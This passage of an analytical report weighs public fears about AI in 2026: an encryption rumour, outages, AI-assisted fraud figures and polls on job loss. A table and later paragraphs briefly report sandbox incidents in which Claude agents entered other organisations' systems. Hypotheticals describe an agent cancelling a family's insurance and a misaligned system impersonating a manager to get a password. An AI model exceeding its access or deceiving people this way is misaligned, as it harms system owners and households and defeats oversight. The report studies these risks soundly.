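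Anthropic then released four papers based on work by an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for post-quantum encryption and digital signatures. The other three support the security of the type of mathematics behind those standards. According to the panel, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2¹¹⁹. The panel also found no new way in the papers for ordinary computers to break this kind of encryption.

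The discovery still matters to people who plan computer security. The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient but could not say whether they would ever improve it enough to threaten the standards. Spies can collect encrypted data now and try to read it decades later, so a government has reason to care about an attack that is impossible today. Most households don't have secrets that will stay valuable for that long.

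### "Can AI crack your bank's encryption?"

On 4 December the personal finance website Money Talks News related the story to its readers' money in *Can AI Crack Your Bank’s Encryption?* (2026). In the article, the accountant Stacy Johnson correctly explains that the rumour was false, that Anthropic's papers concern different mathematics and that nobody is about to break the encryption on a checking account.

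The column then warns readers about scammers who use AI, and suggests agreeing on a secret word with relatives to guard against fake calls. This is sensible advice about a real danger, but it has nothing to do with the rumour or the papers, and it shifts the reader's attention from a question about mathematics to phone scams. The column also links to a security product, and the website discloses that it may earn a commission from such links. The link doesn't make the advice wrong, but it gives the website a commercial reason to end a reassuring story with a new worry.

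Johnson's column openly connects a technical story to a personal harm, a connection that is much harder to observe in someone's mind. But the column is weak evidence that the public had made the same connection. Johnson may have chosen the question because readers were asking it, or because an article about bank accounts suits a personal finance website. The column could also have introduced the rumour to people who had never heard it.

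Other parts of the column describe risks to institutions more directly. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Katharine Braddick, a senior bank regulator at the Bank of England, told British lawmakers that a risk people used to associate with quantum computing might now come from advanced AI. Johnson can be right that customers don't need to do anything about encryption even though their banks have a lot of work to do on it.

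### What people felt in November

No published survey seems to have measured how ordinary people reacted to the RSA rumour. The nearest is an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,623 US citizens, conducted from 20 to 23 November. *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on computer systems in the United States, including 27% who were very worried.

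These interviews took place after the outages and the Java announcement, but before Musk's post and the German review. They also measured a societal concern, so they don't show how many people feared for their own accounts. In October, 73% of respondents to the ABC poll had rated AI hacking a high risk. The ABC question was about the risk from AI, while the interview question was about worry over cyberattacks of any kind, so the difference in results doesn't mean that people had become calmer.

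On 24 November Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* reported that 46% of American voters thought the recent failures were no coincidence. That figure alone does not show how many suspected foreign hackers, the government or an AI system.

Social media posts are a worse guide to what people feel. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) cites an analysis by PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media. The firm estimated that bots (automated accounts) wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages, and 31% of those about Bank of America's outage. An invented statement attributed to the head of JPMorgan Chase encouraged speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers were responsible.

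Bots were common in other discussions too. When Workday, which makes office software, had an outage, bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts but also 27% of the rest. PeakMetrics used software to identify bots and conspiratorial posts, so all of these figures are estimates. People probably wrote the remaining 70% or so of conspiratorial posts, but people who post about conspiracies are not typical of the public.

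Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, describes alarming posts claiming that the banking system would shut down on 17 November and that people would wake up to find $0.00 in their accounts. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes listed an "AI takeover" among the possible causes of a coming disaster. Fact-checkers at France 24 traced the story to a planned test of the US emergency alert system, so it did not begin with a report about AI.

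A few people may have acted on such fears. The Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some Americans were stocking up on emergency supplies. This is not good evidence of mass panic, because "some" could mean a few hundred people or several million. Without a survey, or figures on sales and bank withdrawals, we can't tell whether the reaction was widespread or limited to a few interviewees.

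### Whose money is at risk?

Most of the events of 2026 did more to institutions than to households.

| Event | What happened to institutions | What happened to households | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox incidents | Claude models entered other organisations' systems | No known losses | Agents acted in ways their developer did not intend |
| Attacks reported by Holmes | Hackers attacked banks | Not established | Hackers used it as a tool |
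| Java flaw | Urgent repairs and attempted attacks | No confirmed harm by 19 November | Helped researchers find the flaw |
| US outages | Failures at banks, airlines and software companies | Delayed payments, flights and emails | Unproven, possibly indirect |
| Attack on Ghana's banks | Disruption at dozens of banks | Loss of access, lower limits | Blamed by the central bank |
| Encryption papers | A reason to plan ahead | None | Found the results |

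A large rise in attacks on banks can leave each customer with only a small risk of losing money. Suppose that hackers break into one bank in a hundred each year, and that one break-in in twenty costs the bank's customers money they never get back. Someone with a single account then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a loss each year. If AI doubles the number of break-ins, regulators have twice as many emergencies to handle, but the customer's chance of a loss rises only to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good figures for how often AI-assisted hackers empty household accounts.

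The calculation also treats each bank separately, which may understate the risk. Many banks use the same software, so one flaw could let attackers into many of them at once. Keeping money in two banks would not help a customer if both went down on the same day. Such an outage could seriously harm households even if nobody stole anything, because they might be unable to pay for food or medicine. The fear of losing access to money for days is therefore better supported than the fear that an AI will make it vanish.

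The high level of concern in the polls seems reasonable if people had institutions in mind. AI has made software flaws easier to find, criminals reportedly use it against banks, and institutions have little time to install fixes.

People are more likely to be wrong about the cause. To a customer, a bank app that stops working looks the same whether a criminal, a stray agent or a faulty update is responsible. Anyone who has just read about runaway AI may blame an agent, even though people seem to have been behind the known attacks on banks and most of the US outages seem to have involved no attacker. But an agent could be responsible, since the sandbox incidents show that one can enter real systems without anybody wanting it to.

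The remedy depends on the cause. A strong, unique password helps against a thief who has stolen or guessed the old one, but does little against a flaw like Java4Shell. In *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), John Walsh, the chief technology officer of IGEL Technology, explains that an attacker might not need to compromise a user's computer first, because the weakness is in software the bank runs. Only the bank can fix that software. To reduce the danger from misaligned agents, developers have to train them better and isolate tests from the open internet.

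This division of labour matches the views of the experts in the Delphi study, who judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks but gave developers, governments and other regulators the most responsibility for dealing with them. Worried customers can still take a few useful precautions, such as installing updates and keeping a second way to pay. The account that predicted balances of $0.00 gave worse advice. It told people to move their money into cryptocurrency, which would have exposed them to sharp changes in price, and the shutdown this was meant to protect them from did not happen.

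Changing a bank password would not have helped even if the RSA rumour had been true. An attacker who could break the encryption might have been able to pose as the bank's website and collect the new password as the customer typed it.

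## Fraud and impersonation

AI can help fraudsters persuade a bank's customers to send them money, which does not require breaking the bank's encryption. JL Partners polled more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026, and *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026) reports that 37% put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns, more than chose anything else. In the same poll, 32% chose inaccurate information from chatbots, 28% chose surveillance and 24% chose a loss of human creativity.

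Because respondents could choose only three concerns, many of the other 63% may worry about scams too. The article describes the fear as one of "falling for" AI fraud, which sounds personal, but doesn't give the question's wording. In the Clearer Thinking study, where scams also ranked near the top, Travis M. found that only 2.4% of participants were more worried about themselves than about society. Some people who fear AI scams may be thinking of an elderly parent or the public. The closest comparable figure from outside the United States is the 76% in the Ipsos survey who worried about hacking for fraud or espionage, with or without AI.

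Most people would worry about scams even without reports of AI risk. The title of AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) states the main result of a February 2026 poll of Americans. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) also describes a Gallup survey in which about one adult in ten said that, the year before, a scammer had tricked someone in their household into losing money or giving access to an account. Porschel Smith, a 22-year-old who gets several scam calls a day, said some scammers "hack your account and pretend as if they're someone that you know".

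### How AI changes each step of a scam

Suppose a scammer wants to phone a woman and pretend to be her grandson, who is in trouble and needs money. He has to find her number, learn that she has a grandson and get a recording of the grandson's voice. Families post much of this online, and a short clip from social media can be enough to clone a voice. In investment fraud, the target may come to the scammer instead, by answering an advertisement or joining an online group. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes AI-generated videos in which a celebrity or chief executive seems to endorse the scheme.

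Scammers can use chatbots to quickly write official-sounding emails in the name of a company's boss, or a profile and script for a romance scam, so clumsy wording is no longer a reliable warning sign. For a phone call, a program can read the script in the voice of the victim's grandson. Scammers can also fake video. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after a video call with a fake version of its chief financial officer.

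Romance and investment scams can require long conversations. According to the FBI, AI lets scammers generate thousands of them, each of which looks different to its recipient. People used to have to type them. Much cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These organisations probably pay little for labour, so AI may save them less money than one would expect, but it could still help them approach many more people.

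AI seems to have changed the last step of a scam, getting paid, the least. The victim still has to make a transfer, buy cryptocurrency or hand something over. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collected gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, an average of more than $400,000 per complaint.

The victim also has to believe the story. Investment scammers often begin with small payments and show people fake profits to encourage larger ones. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, points out that customers who trust the person they are paying will probably ignore a warning from their bank. Banks told Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments made through a British system for linking accounts, that they thought fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that manipulating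 people was still the main method. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the steps above. AI has made it easier to prepare and deliver a lie, but the FBI's list of possible uses doesn't show how many more people believe the lie as a result.

### What the official figures show

Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That was up from about $12.8 billion the year before, and about half of it came from investment scams.

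Reported fraud losses have increased, but AI cannot be the whole reason. Losses were about $3 billion in 2020, judging by the FTC's figures, and nearly $9 billion in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so reported losses had roughly tripled before most people had used a chatbot. The FTC attributes the long rise largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. AI may have helped scammers take such large sums in the last few years, but the testimony does not measure this.

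In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The share of complaints that mention AI varies with the type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of this type | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Romance and false relationships | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
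| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Fake business emails | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Phishing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other details. A program that writes fluent messages should be especially useful for it, yet only about one phishing complaint in 240 mentions AI. It is more likely that victims can't tell whether AI wrote the message than that criminals seldom use AI for phishing. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved. Because these complaints mention AI only when victims notice it, counting them misses the cases where AI was most convincing.

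The count could also be too high in places, because "reporting AI-related information" is a loose description of the complaints it covers. Someone who lost their savings to a company that promised profits from an AI trading program might well mention AI, even if the scammer had never used any. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products could make. The count also can't show a trend, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

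Criminals in Britain stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. Of this, £576.4 million came from scams in which victims sent the money themselves, up 19% from the year before. City AM's headline, *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, attributes the surge to AI. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an AI-generated summary that the OECD says does not represent its official views, attributes the whole £576 million to criminals' use of AI. But that sum covers all such scams, including those that didn't use AI.

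In Britain, losses to people posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Losses to investment and romance scams were the highest on record, although some of those scams started years earlier and the victims have only now found out. If cloned voices were behind the rise in British fraud, impersonation losses would probably have risen too. They did rise in the United States, where the FTC (2026) reports that losses to people posing as businesses went from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, and losses to people posing as the government from $789 million to about $920 million. Scammers in both countries can use the same AI tools, so something else probably explains part of the difference. UK Finance credits the banks' investment in prevention and their efforts to educate customers, which is plausible, though UK Finance represents the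 banks.

### Sixty dollars a head

The $15.9 billion lost in 2025 averages about $60 for each of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. The $893 million in the FBI's AI-related complaints averages less than $3.50 per adult. Both averages look small because they include the many adults who lost nothing, so they understate what victims lost.

Most people lose nothing to fraud in a given year, but a few lose a painful amount and a very few lose their retirement savings. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) found that 13% of the people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and that this group accounted for 93% of the money lost. Their average loss was more than 80 times that of the others. Adults over 60 reported losing money less often than younger adults, but their median loss was higher, at $900, and reached $1,650 among those over 80.

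Many losses go unreported. Gallup found that many victims did not report a scam because they doubted it would help them get their money back. To estimate the unreported losses, the FTC used a study that matched customer records from nine fraud cases against official complaints. The study found that about 2.0% of victims complained when average losses were under $1,000, and 6.7% when they were higher. For 2024, people reported $154 million in losses below $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing the first figure by 0.02 and the second by 0.067 gives about $7.7 billion and $188 billion, or about $196 billion in total.

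Almost all of that estimate depends on how many people report very large losses, and none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. The FTC therefore made a second, lower estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it. The average loss per adult in 2024 was between about $120 and $740, depending on the reporting rate for large losses, which nobody has measured.

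For an individual, the chance of a loss is more useful than the average. An American who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a scammer will deceive someone in their household this year is in line with Gallup's result. The same estimate for AI scams is much harder to check. The FBI received about one AI-related complaint for every 12,000 adults. If only one victim in twenty complained, about one adult in 600 was a victim, and the share would be higher if most victims never noticed the AI. So the records support a strong fear of scams, but they can't show whether people who fear AI scams in particular are too afraid.

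### Call-backs, passwords and their limits

The best-known defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call back. A woman whose grandson seems to be in trouble can ring the number she already has for him. However good the imitation is, the scammer can't answer the grandson's phone unless he has also taken control of it. Relatives can also agree on a password in person, keep it offline, and refuse to send money to any caller who doesn't know it. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether a voice is real, and that judgment will only become harder.

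Calling back also works for companies and official bodies. If an employee receives an unusual payment request on a video call, a second call to a known number could expose a fraud. FTC staff phone people who seem to be in the middle of a scam, often one involving someone posing as FTC staff, and can find it hard to convince them that the call is genuine. These people can look up the agency's number and call it instead of trying to judge which caller sounds more honest.

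But calls from fake relatives account for only a small part of the reported losses. The FBI puts losses from these "distress" scams at just over $5 million in 2025, less than 1% of losses in AI-related complaints, while investment scams made up 71%. A family password is useless against investment scams, because the scammer gains the victim's trust without posing as a relative.

Protecting against investment fraud is slower and less straightforward. People can look the firm up in a regulator's register, using contact details they found themselves, and talk to somebody who has no stake in the deal. Having to pay a tax or fee before withdrawing their own money is a strong warning sign, since the FBI describes this as the usual last stage of a cryptocurrency investment scam. An offer to recover the money afterwards may be another scam. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about fake cryptocurrency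 recovery services in 2025.

Acting quickly can help victims recover money they have already sent. In 2024 the FBI used an emergency procedure with banks in 2,651 cases, freezing $469 million of the $651.5 million that victims had reported losing. Those cases had to meet certain criteria, so other victims probably have worse odds. In Britain, banks now have to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending money. UK Finance says that victims got back 88% of covered losses in the first year of the rules. Reimbursement does not stop the fraud, but it means that the same scam may do much less harm to a household in Britain than to one in the United States.

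### Why fraud is a poor stand-in for misalignment

Someone who hears that researchers are worried about misaligned AI may conclude that criminals will clone their daughter's voice. That danger is real, but it isn't the one the researchers meant. In a cloned-voice scam, a person who wants money chooses the victim and tells the program what to do. Police can arrest that person, and a bank can freeze the account. A misaligned system might cause harm without any human accomplice for police to arrest.

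The defences differ just as much. An AI agent that pays a family's bills might decide that the best way to keep the account in credit is to cancel the home insurance. Nobody has impersonated anyone, so there is no suspicious call to return and a secret word would not help. The family could limit what the agent is allowed to do without asking them, but the developer would have to fix the fault itself.

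Fraud and misalignment overlap somewhat, because a misaligned system could deceive people with the same fake voices that criminals use. It could, for instance, pose as a manager to get a password from an employee. Calling the manager back would protect the company whether the caller was a criminal or an AI system, but a misaligned system could still try something else.

Worrying about scams is still reasonable, because scams are common, ruin some victims, and can sometimes be prevented with ordinary precautions. A person who agrees on a family password after misunderstanding a story about runaway AI has done something sensible. The misunderstanding becomes harmful if they think the password has dealt with the danger in the story, or if they listen so closely for artificial voices that they are less careful when a real person asks for money.

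Plenty of fraud still involves no AI. In April 2025 two customers of a British bank paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters, then came back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud.

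## Job loss: expected for the country more than for oneself

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but most American workers are not worried about their own. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A Quinnipiac University Poll in March, which set no time limit, found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities.

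Fewer people expect losses over 20 years than over ten, even though a longer period gives AI more time to replace people. This may be because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose. Among those who gave an opinion, about 83% expected fewer jobs.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 22% in 2023, when Gallup (2023) asked about this and other setbacks "happening to you, personally, in the near future".

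Part of the gap comes from comparing questions about different time periods. A bookkeeper can believe that AI will do most bookkeeping by 2036 and still feel safe in the near future. But Quinnipiac University polls found a gap even though neither question set a time limit. In April 2025, 56% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, while 21% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. By March 2026, the figures had risen to 70% and 30%.

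The gap also appears among workers, so it does not arise because retired people are gloomier. In the 2026 poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 69% of all workers were not concerned about losing their own job to it. Those shares overlap, so at least about 40% of workers expected fewer opportunities but were not concerned about their own job.

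The gap also remains when pollsters ask workers what they expect instead of what worries them. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) reports that about 19% of American workers think new technology, automation or AI is somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years.

### Taking out the people who don't work

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. Of those surveyed, 29% were worried, 41% were not worried and 30% were not working. The 29% figure understates worry among workers because it is a share of all adults, including retired people and others who have no job to lose. Among the 70% who were working, about 41% were worried (29 ÷ 70).

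The same calculation changes the comparison between groups.

| Group | Worried, as a share of everyone | Not working | Worried, as a share of those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Aged 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 8% | 73% | 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 26% | 43% | 46% |
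| Heavy users of AI | 31% | 26% | 42% |

Workers over 65 are about as worried as workers under 30. People over 65 as a whole seem almost untroubled because 73% of them don't work. Heavy users of AI are more likely than non-users to be worried overall, but less likely among people who work, because so many non-users have no job. Only about 80 of the over-65s and 110 of the non-users were working, so small differences between these groups are unreliable.

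The gap between country and self also depends on the choice of denominator. In the Annenberg survey's later round, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs. The gap is 29 points if the figure for self is 29%, but only 17 points if it is 41%.

Annenberg's 41% is well above the 27% and 30% in the other two polls. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked about reduced hours as well as lost jobs, and more people can imagine losing some hours than losing their occupation. Only 10% of adults, or about 14% of those working, were "very worried".

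However, leaving out everyone who is "not working" excludes a 22-year-old graduate who can't find a first job as well as a retired teacher. The graduate may have more reason than anyone to worry about AI, but is missing from the 41%. Quinnipiac and Gallup also leave such people out, because they ask only people with jobs about losing one to technology.

### The gap outside work

When pollsters ask about AI in general, people also rate it as worse for society than for themselves, though the difference is sometimes small. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. The gap almost disappeared for the most negative answer, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 15% calling it extremely bad for them.

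In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. A comparison of each person's two answers showed that 54% were equally concerned about both, 43% were more concerned about society, and only about ten people were more concerned about themselves.

| Poll | Country or society | Oneself |
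|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 2025 | 56% expect fewer job opportunities | 21% of workers concerned about their own job |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers concerned about their own job |
| Gallup and Saad (two surveys) | 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years | 27% of workers worried about their own job |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 58% expect harm to jobs within ten years | About 41% of workers worried about losing their job or hours |
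| ABC News | 57% call AI bad for society | 49% call it bad for them |
| Travis M. | 55% highly concerned | 35% highly concerned |

The gap between what people expect for the country and for themselves is widest for jobs, but the job questions are also the least alike. The national questions are about whether the number of jobs will fall, while the personal ones are about the complete loss of the respondent's own job. ABC worded its questions about society and self almost identically and found a gap of only eight points.

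Many people apparently expect AI to make their lives worse without expecting it to take their own job. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% the year before.

### Why people expect to keep their jobs

People may be too optimistic about their own prospects. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. The poll does not test this idea. Workers compared their own job with the whole country's, and some, such as roofers, may be right to feel safer than the average American worker.

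To test for optimism, researchers would have to compare people who face similar risks. Suppose 100 accountants at one firm each put their own chance of being replaced at 10% and the average colleague's at 30%. Their actual chances must average out to the group's average, so at least one set of estimates is wrong. If 30 of them lost their jobs, the researchers would know that the accountants had underestimated their own risk.

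Workers may instead know things about their own jobs that they don't know about other people's. A nurse knows how much of a shift is spent lifting and calming patients, but may think of an insurance clerk's job as typing. Makridis found some support for this explanation. Workers are more likely to fear losing their jobs to generative AI when it can do more of the tasks in their occupation, so their answers reflect at least some of the real differences between jobs.

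But knowing more about AI does not seem to make workers feel safer. In most rounds of the Gallup study between 2023 and 2026, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Only 3% to 4% of workers overall held this view in most rounds. Makridis suggests that frequent users watch AI become part of their daily work and may start to feel expendable.

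This result may be compatible with Anthropic's finding that daily users worried less about job loss, because Anthropic asked how worried people were, whereas Gallup asked workers to predict what would happen to their own jobs. A programmer who uses AI all day might doubt that it will cause mass unemployment and still expect programmers to lose their jobs.

Makridis also found that workers who strongly agreed that their employer cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were six or seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement. These workers could have another kind of inside knowledge, if considerate employers are slower to replace people. They could also be wrong to feel safer, because a kind manager may have no say over the budget.

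News coverage may also help explain the gap. People can observe their own workplace, but they learn about the national job market largely from the media. Gizmodo reports that the heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to consider AI before hiring a person, and that the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people. Such announcements reach millions of people who work elsewhere, and whose own workplaces may look better. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that in early 2026, 34% of American workers said their employer was expanding its workforce and 21% said it was cutting back.

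In the Quinnipiac polls, pessimism about jobs rose by 14 points for the country and nine points for workers' own jobs. If news affected only what people thought about the country, worry about their own jobs should have stayed flat. News may influence both beliefs, or workers may have begun to see changes around them. A better test would ask the same people how closely they follow AI news, then check whether the gap between national and personal worry is wider among those who follow it most. The evidence for the theory of psychological distance is too weak to add much, though the theory might seem to fit because people's own jobs are closer to them than the national economy.

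### Both beliefs can be true

None of these explanations is necessary if people are right about both the country and their own jobs. Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten over the next decade. Everyone who expects fewer jobs will be right, and so will about nine in ten of the workers who expect to keep theirs.

Jobs can disappear without anyone being dismissed. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and ten leave each year to retire or work elsewhere. The company normally replaces all ten, but because of AI it starts to hire only five. After four years it has 80 employees and has not fired anyone. The 20 people it would otherwise have hired have lost out, though most of them will never know it. Employees who told a pollster that they weren't worried about losing their own jobs were right, and so were those who predicted fewer jobs overall.

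Existing employees lose something too if many companies do the same. An employee who dislikes her job will find it harder to leave and may have less power to ask for a raise, even though her job is safe. Asking whether she fears that her job will become obsolete would not detect this.

### Concrete without being personal

The gap between pessimism about jobs in general and worry about one's own job makes it less likely that people automatically see AI risk as a threat to themselves. If they did, the two should be almost equally common. Many people instead see AI as a problem mainly for others.

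People can turn an abstract danger into a concrete one without fearing for themselves. In polls, many people who expect AI to reduce jobs don't expect to lose their own. The polls don't show how many of them were first thinking about uncontrollable AI, because most of them could have got the idea from a story about jobs.

Between a quarter and two-fifths of American workers still worry about their own jobs, depending on the question, and that share has grown. The gap between what people expect for the country and for themselves is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone personalises AI risk, but a large minority may still do so.

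### What employment records show

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then tracked employment in each group. They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

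Young workers were the exception. After 2022, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left the exposed groups with about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 19% gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving, much as in the imaginary company that replaced half its leavers. The figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers were sacked. Someone who was 25 in November 2022 is now in their late twenties, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls unless employers keep hiring new ones.

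They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes high rates a less likely explanation. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people used it to support their work.

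The economists Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the study's diagnosis flawed. They were responding to an earlier version, which reported a 16% decline. That figure is not directly comparable with the new 19%, because the earlier estimate adjusted for changes at each firm and the new one does not. By the new method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by about four points in a year.

French data show a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, a figure that refers to fewer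 new hires rather than dismissals.

In Canada, however, a study by the national statistics agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown would produce that pattern, because employers who are short of money usually stop hiring before they start firing, which hurts people without experience first.

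Örebro University's Swedish study *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. It suggests that AI may also play a part, because in fields related to AI, young people are finding it harder to get jobs while employment among older workers is rising. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo found that the changes linked to AI had come mainly through hiring rather than the loss of existing jobs.

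Experienced workers' confidence has so far fit the record quite well. The number of jobs nationally has not fallen as people expected, but most polls asked about the next ten or twenty years, so four years of data can't show that people were wrong. AI agents can also do far more now than they could for most of those four years.

Young people's views are harder to assess. In the Annenberg survey, workers under 30 were less worried about their jobs than those aged 30 to 49, although the payroll data suggest that AI has affected the youngest workers most. Those under 30 may be underestimating the danger, but the survey result describes young people who already have jobs, and the people most at risk are still looking for work. Young adults have become more pessimistic about the country as a whole. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to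 reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

### "Someone they know"

Axios' *Youth poll*, conducted with Generation Lab in July and August 2026, surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34. It found that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Because this figure is based on respondents' beliefs and includes job losses among people they knew, it does not establish how many young Americans have lost jobs to AI.

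The words "someone they know" make a rare event look common, because one person who loses a job has many acquaintances. Suppose one person in 500 has lost a job to AI, these people are scattered at random, and each respondent knows 150 people. The chance that neither a respondent nor any of the 150 acquaintances has lost a job to AI is (499/500)^151, or about 74%. The other 26% of respondents can truthfully answer yes, which is close to the poll's result, even though only 0.2% of people lost a job to AI.

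The real rate could be higher or lower. People who work in the same industry tend to know one another, so job losses may be concentrated in a few social circles, and more losses would then be needed to reach 27%. Respondents may also have counted only close friends. Asking respondents only about themselves would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

The answers also depend on what people believe causes job losses. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said that AI is an easy "faceless thing" to blame. A young man whose friend lost a customer service job may assume that a chatbot was responsible when the company had lost a contract.

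James and Pendell asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to explain in their own words why they had been let go, and only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason. This is consistent with the Axios poll, since a large share of young people could know about a small share of layoffs. But the 1% figure could be too low, because many of those laid off mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and a manager who restructures a department because of AI might not tell the staff that. Employers can also overstate AI's role. Gizmodo notes that some companies that blamed AI for layoffs have been accused of using it as a scapegoat.

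The 1% also covers only people who were laid off and had not found another job. It leaves out people who were never hired, the group in which the payroll studies found the clearest change.

### When the AI works as intended

Almost none of this evidence is about misalignment. If a law firm stops hiring trainees because an AI model checks contracts well, the model is doing what its developer and the firm want.

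Better alignment could even speed up such losses. A firm may keep an employee because it doesn't trust an agent to work unsupervised. If developers make agents that reliably follow instructions, that reason disappears. So when a worker fears for her job because she hears that AI systems are hard to control, that difficulty may be helping her keep it, since employers need people to watch unpredictable agents.

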